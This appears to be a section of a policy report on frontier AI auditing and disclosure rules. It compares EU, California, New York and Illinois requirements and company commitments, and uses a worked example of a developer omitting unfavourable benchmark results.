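Disclosure can also confuse people who aren't experts. Dhar and colleagues want a one-page form because they find system cards often too long and technical for policymakers. But a short form can mislead too, as the single safety score for OLMo 2 does. People might also take "moderate assurance" to mean that a model is moderately safe. Brundage and colleagues warn of a similar confusion in financial auditing, where the public often believes that an audit guarantees there is no fraud. They suggest that the audited company publish a summary of the audit, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. This would help if the summary also said what the auditor didn't check.

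A more serious worry is that companies will fill in the forms without becoming more open. Dhar and colleagues call this "compliance washing", meaning that a developer meets a legal requirement with an incomplete or flattering disclosure. Their form is vulnerable to it because nobody checks the entries.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. Because companies could then look for a lenient auditor, the group also wants an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises auditors of public companies in the United States. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether it reached the same conclusion.

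Some checklist items are easier to satisfy with empty words than others. A company can explain its choice of benchmarks by calling them "relevant and well established", and nobody can prove otherwise. A list of the tests it ran is harder to fake because an auditor can compare it with the company's logs.

### What companies and governments have adopted

Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, didn't exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. But Brundage and colleagues also counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level AAL-1. Their description of AAL-1 centres on testing the model, whereas METR worked mainly from documents and written questions. Readers would therefore need to know what an auditor did as well as which level it claimed.

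OpenAI says it has let METR and Apollo Research see its models' written reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. It has also published extracts from its agreements with outside testers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Homewood and colleagues reported in May 2025 that Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. These are modest but real steps, although a company can commit to a review without saying what it will let the reviewer see or what it will publish.

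There is less evidence that developers have adopted EvalCards. Dhar and colleagues made the sample cards for three popular models themselves and had difficulty finding consistent information.

Government guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026 and said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) described the draft's practices as voluntary. The international network built on the draft in its own guidance in July 2026, so governments are starting to give evaluators similar advice. None of these steps commits a developer to publishing a list of every test it ran.

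## What laws and company policies require

Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have started to turn some of these recommendations into duties, with rules on what developers of frontier models must disclose about catastrophic risk. Someone checking a safety case needs to know whether the rules require a developer to report its evaluations, explain why it chose them, name its comparators, give an outsider the evidence and publish what the outsider found. As of December 2026, no audit duty is yet in force in any of the three states.

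### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act puts obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that it meets them, though following the code isn't conclusive evidence. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess a model fully before putting it on the market. They must identify the risks, run evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this far beyond what the industry was doing.

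The AI Office also gets the company's unredacted safety framework within five business days of its confirmation. The framework must justify its criteria for acceptable risk, so a signatory can't simply announce a threshold. Every update needs a dated changelog that gives the reasons for the changes. This record would help a regulator follow changes like Anthropic's rewording of its novel-weapons threshold in August 2026.

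According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when this is needed to reduce risks. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but Kris Yotam's wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions. A company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is similarly safe to another that already complies with the code.

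The rule sensibly avoids repeating a full assessment for a slightly changed model, but it makes the choice of benchmarks and comparison model more important. Suppose a new model and an older one both average 38% on eight hacking benchmarks. On four others, the new model averages 80% and the older one 45%. Across all twelve, the new model averages 52% and the older one about 40%. A company that compared them only on the first eight could avoid the outside evaluation most likely to reveal the difference. The AI Office would have to catch the mistake by asking about the benchmarks the company hadn't used.

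If a model excused in this way could serve as the reference for the next one, small increases could add up, as they can with marginal risk.

### What three states ask developers to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, uses much of the same wording and also requires an audit.

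The main duties in New York and Illinois apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires such a developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include all this in a system card.

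| Must the developer... | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| report its evaluations? | Summaries of assessments and results | The same, in a machine-readable format |
| explain why it chose them? | No | No |
| name its comparators? | No | No |
| give an outsider the evidence? | No | Yes, an annual auditor from 2028 |
| publish the outsider's findings? | No | A summary and a redacted report |

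A summary can be very short, so a developer could probably comply with much less detail than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave in the 2025 biology reports that Reed and colleagues found inadequate. All three states require the developer to describe how it sets its capability thresholds, but it can do this without explaining why it chose one benchmark over another. Illinois intends its machine-readable summaries to help people verify claims about models. The summaries should make score databases easier to build, but the databases still won't contain results that developers left out.

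New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the state's financial regulator, which will administer the RAISE Act, may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The regulator could use this power to ask for a list of every dangerous-capability test a developer ran. The original bill would have required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

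The laws do limit one comparison a developer might make. They exclude the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. To use this exclusion, a developer could point to something like a textbook or a website that gives the same dangerous advice, but not to a rival's model. The EU's similarly safe rule, in contrast, lets a developer use another AI model as the reference.

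New York and Illinois also ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. This could cover selective reporting, because a true average can mislead if the developer has left out the worst results. But the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had dropped four benchmarks would say it honestly thought their tasks were unrealistic. Without a record made before the results came in, a prosecutor might struggle to prove otherwise.

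### Illinois's annual audit

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor gets all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

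The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". METR, for example, takes no payment for its reviews of Anthropic but gets free use of the company's models, and it isn't clear whether that free use would count.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also describe the audit's method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It has to describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, so readers will at least learn what kinds of evidence the auditor reviewed.

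The audit checks compliance, so vague promises in the company's framework would weaken it, as they would the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose. But the audit may cover more than the framework. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as covering the Act's framework requirements, while the Act's text covers the whole section containing those requirements, which also bans misleading statements. An auditor could therefore argue that checking compliance includes checking whether a published average misleads, and that this requires seeing the full list of tests.

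The audit isn't a condition of releasing a model, either. Anthropic announced at least five models in the six months from April 2026. At that pace, an auditor who reviews the evidence once a year could be reviewing it for models the company has already replaced.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. An audit at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels could cost at least as much as the first fine. A company might therefore save money by skipping its first audit, though it would risk a lawsuit and bad publicity.

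### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws that the governor approved in September 2026 regulate the people who check AI systems but don't require developers to hire them.

SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must tell the state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Once designated, they must send the state and the legislature an annual summary of their methods, which they may redact. The law requires these verifiers to disclose more about their choice of benchmarks than SB 53 requires of developers. But it also states that no developer has to use a verifier, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary.

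AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state starting in 2029. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This is one of the most useful duties in these laws because it would let a reader tell a clean result from one based on half the records. However, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

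### A missing benchmark under these laws

The imaginary developer from the discussion of assurance levels illustrates the combined effect of these duties. It published an average of 38% on eight private hacking benchmarks, below its danger threshold of 50%, and left out four others that would have raised the average to 52%. Suppose it releases the model in all three states and the EU in early 2028, and its system card contains only the 38% average, the threshold and the conclusion that the model can't carry out a serious attack by itself.

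A member of the public would get that card, the safety framework and eventually the redacted Illinois audit report. They could see whether the auditor had looked at test records, but probably not which benchmarks the developer ran. A freedom of information request in Illinois wouldn't help, because the Act exempts the unredacted audit report and the auditor's working papers. According to Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws rule out private lawsuits. Both states will let the public report critical safety incidents, which don't include missing benchmarks.

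The Illinois auditor has the best chance of finding the other four benchmarks. It can ask for the records, and to withhold them the developer would have to argue that they weren't reasonably necessary. If the auditor saw the records and thought the published average was misleading, its report would have to explain this as a material deviation. The developer could still redact details to protect trade secrets.

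Regulators would start with less information than the auditor. Illinois officials receive the redacted audit report, and the Act doesn't give them a right to the full version. They and New York's regulator also get confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that developers use internally. These summaries might mention the hacking tests but could leave out details. The Illinois attorney general could sue over a misleading statement and would presumably be able to demand the test records in court, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing. In the EU, the AI Office would have the model report and the unredacted framework, and could compare the eight benchmarks with the tests the framework describes.

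An employee might provide that reason. Illinois protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a violation to the authorities, and they can use the attorney general's hotline. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds these protections stronger than California's, while New York's law has none. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken the law or created a substantial danger. Knowing that the full average was 52% might well give them reasonable cause.

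### What companies have promised

Some voluntary company commitments could give outsiders better access than these laws do. Anthropic's policy lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, require an external review of a risk report. The Trust hadn't used this power when the August 2026 Risk Report came out, and readers can't count on a review because the Trust doesn't have to require one. Anthropic could have the Trust state after each report whether it considered a review and why it decided for or against one.

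In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice when a company left a benchmark out of its published results, but only if they could see every test of dangerous capabilities. They would also need to be free to report an omission without the company's approval.

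These pledges go beyond the access METR had for its Frontier Risk Report earlier that year, but METR has published that report. The pledges should count as evidence about a particular model only when an embedded evaluator has reported on that model.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training runs, though the proposal doesn't oblige it to produce them. A developer would have to argue that training a model was safe before it could test the finished model. An inability argument at that stage would be a forecast, based on earlier models and the planned amount of training. If the developer also named its tests and thresholds, the case would also serve as a registered plan, and reviewers could later compare the forecast with what happened.

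Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to press reports. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company would face no legal penalty under it for hiring a lenient auditor or none at all.

A voluntary accord is also unlikely to replace the audit in Illinois, because it doesn't require independent audits. The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.
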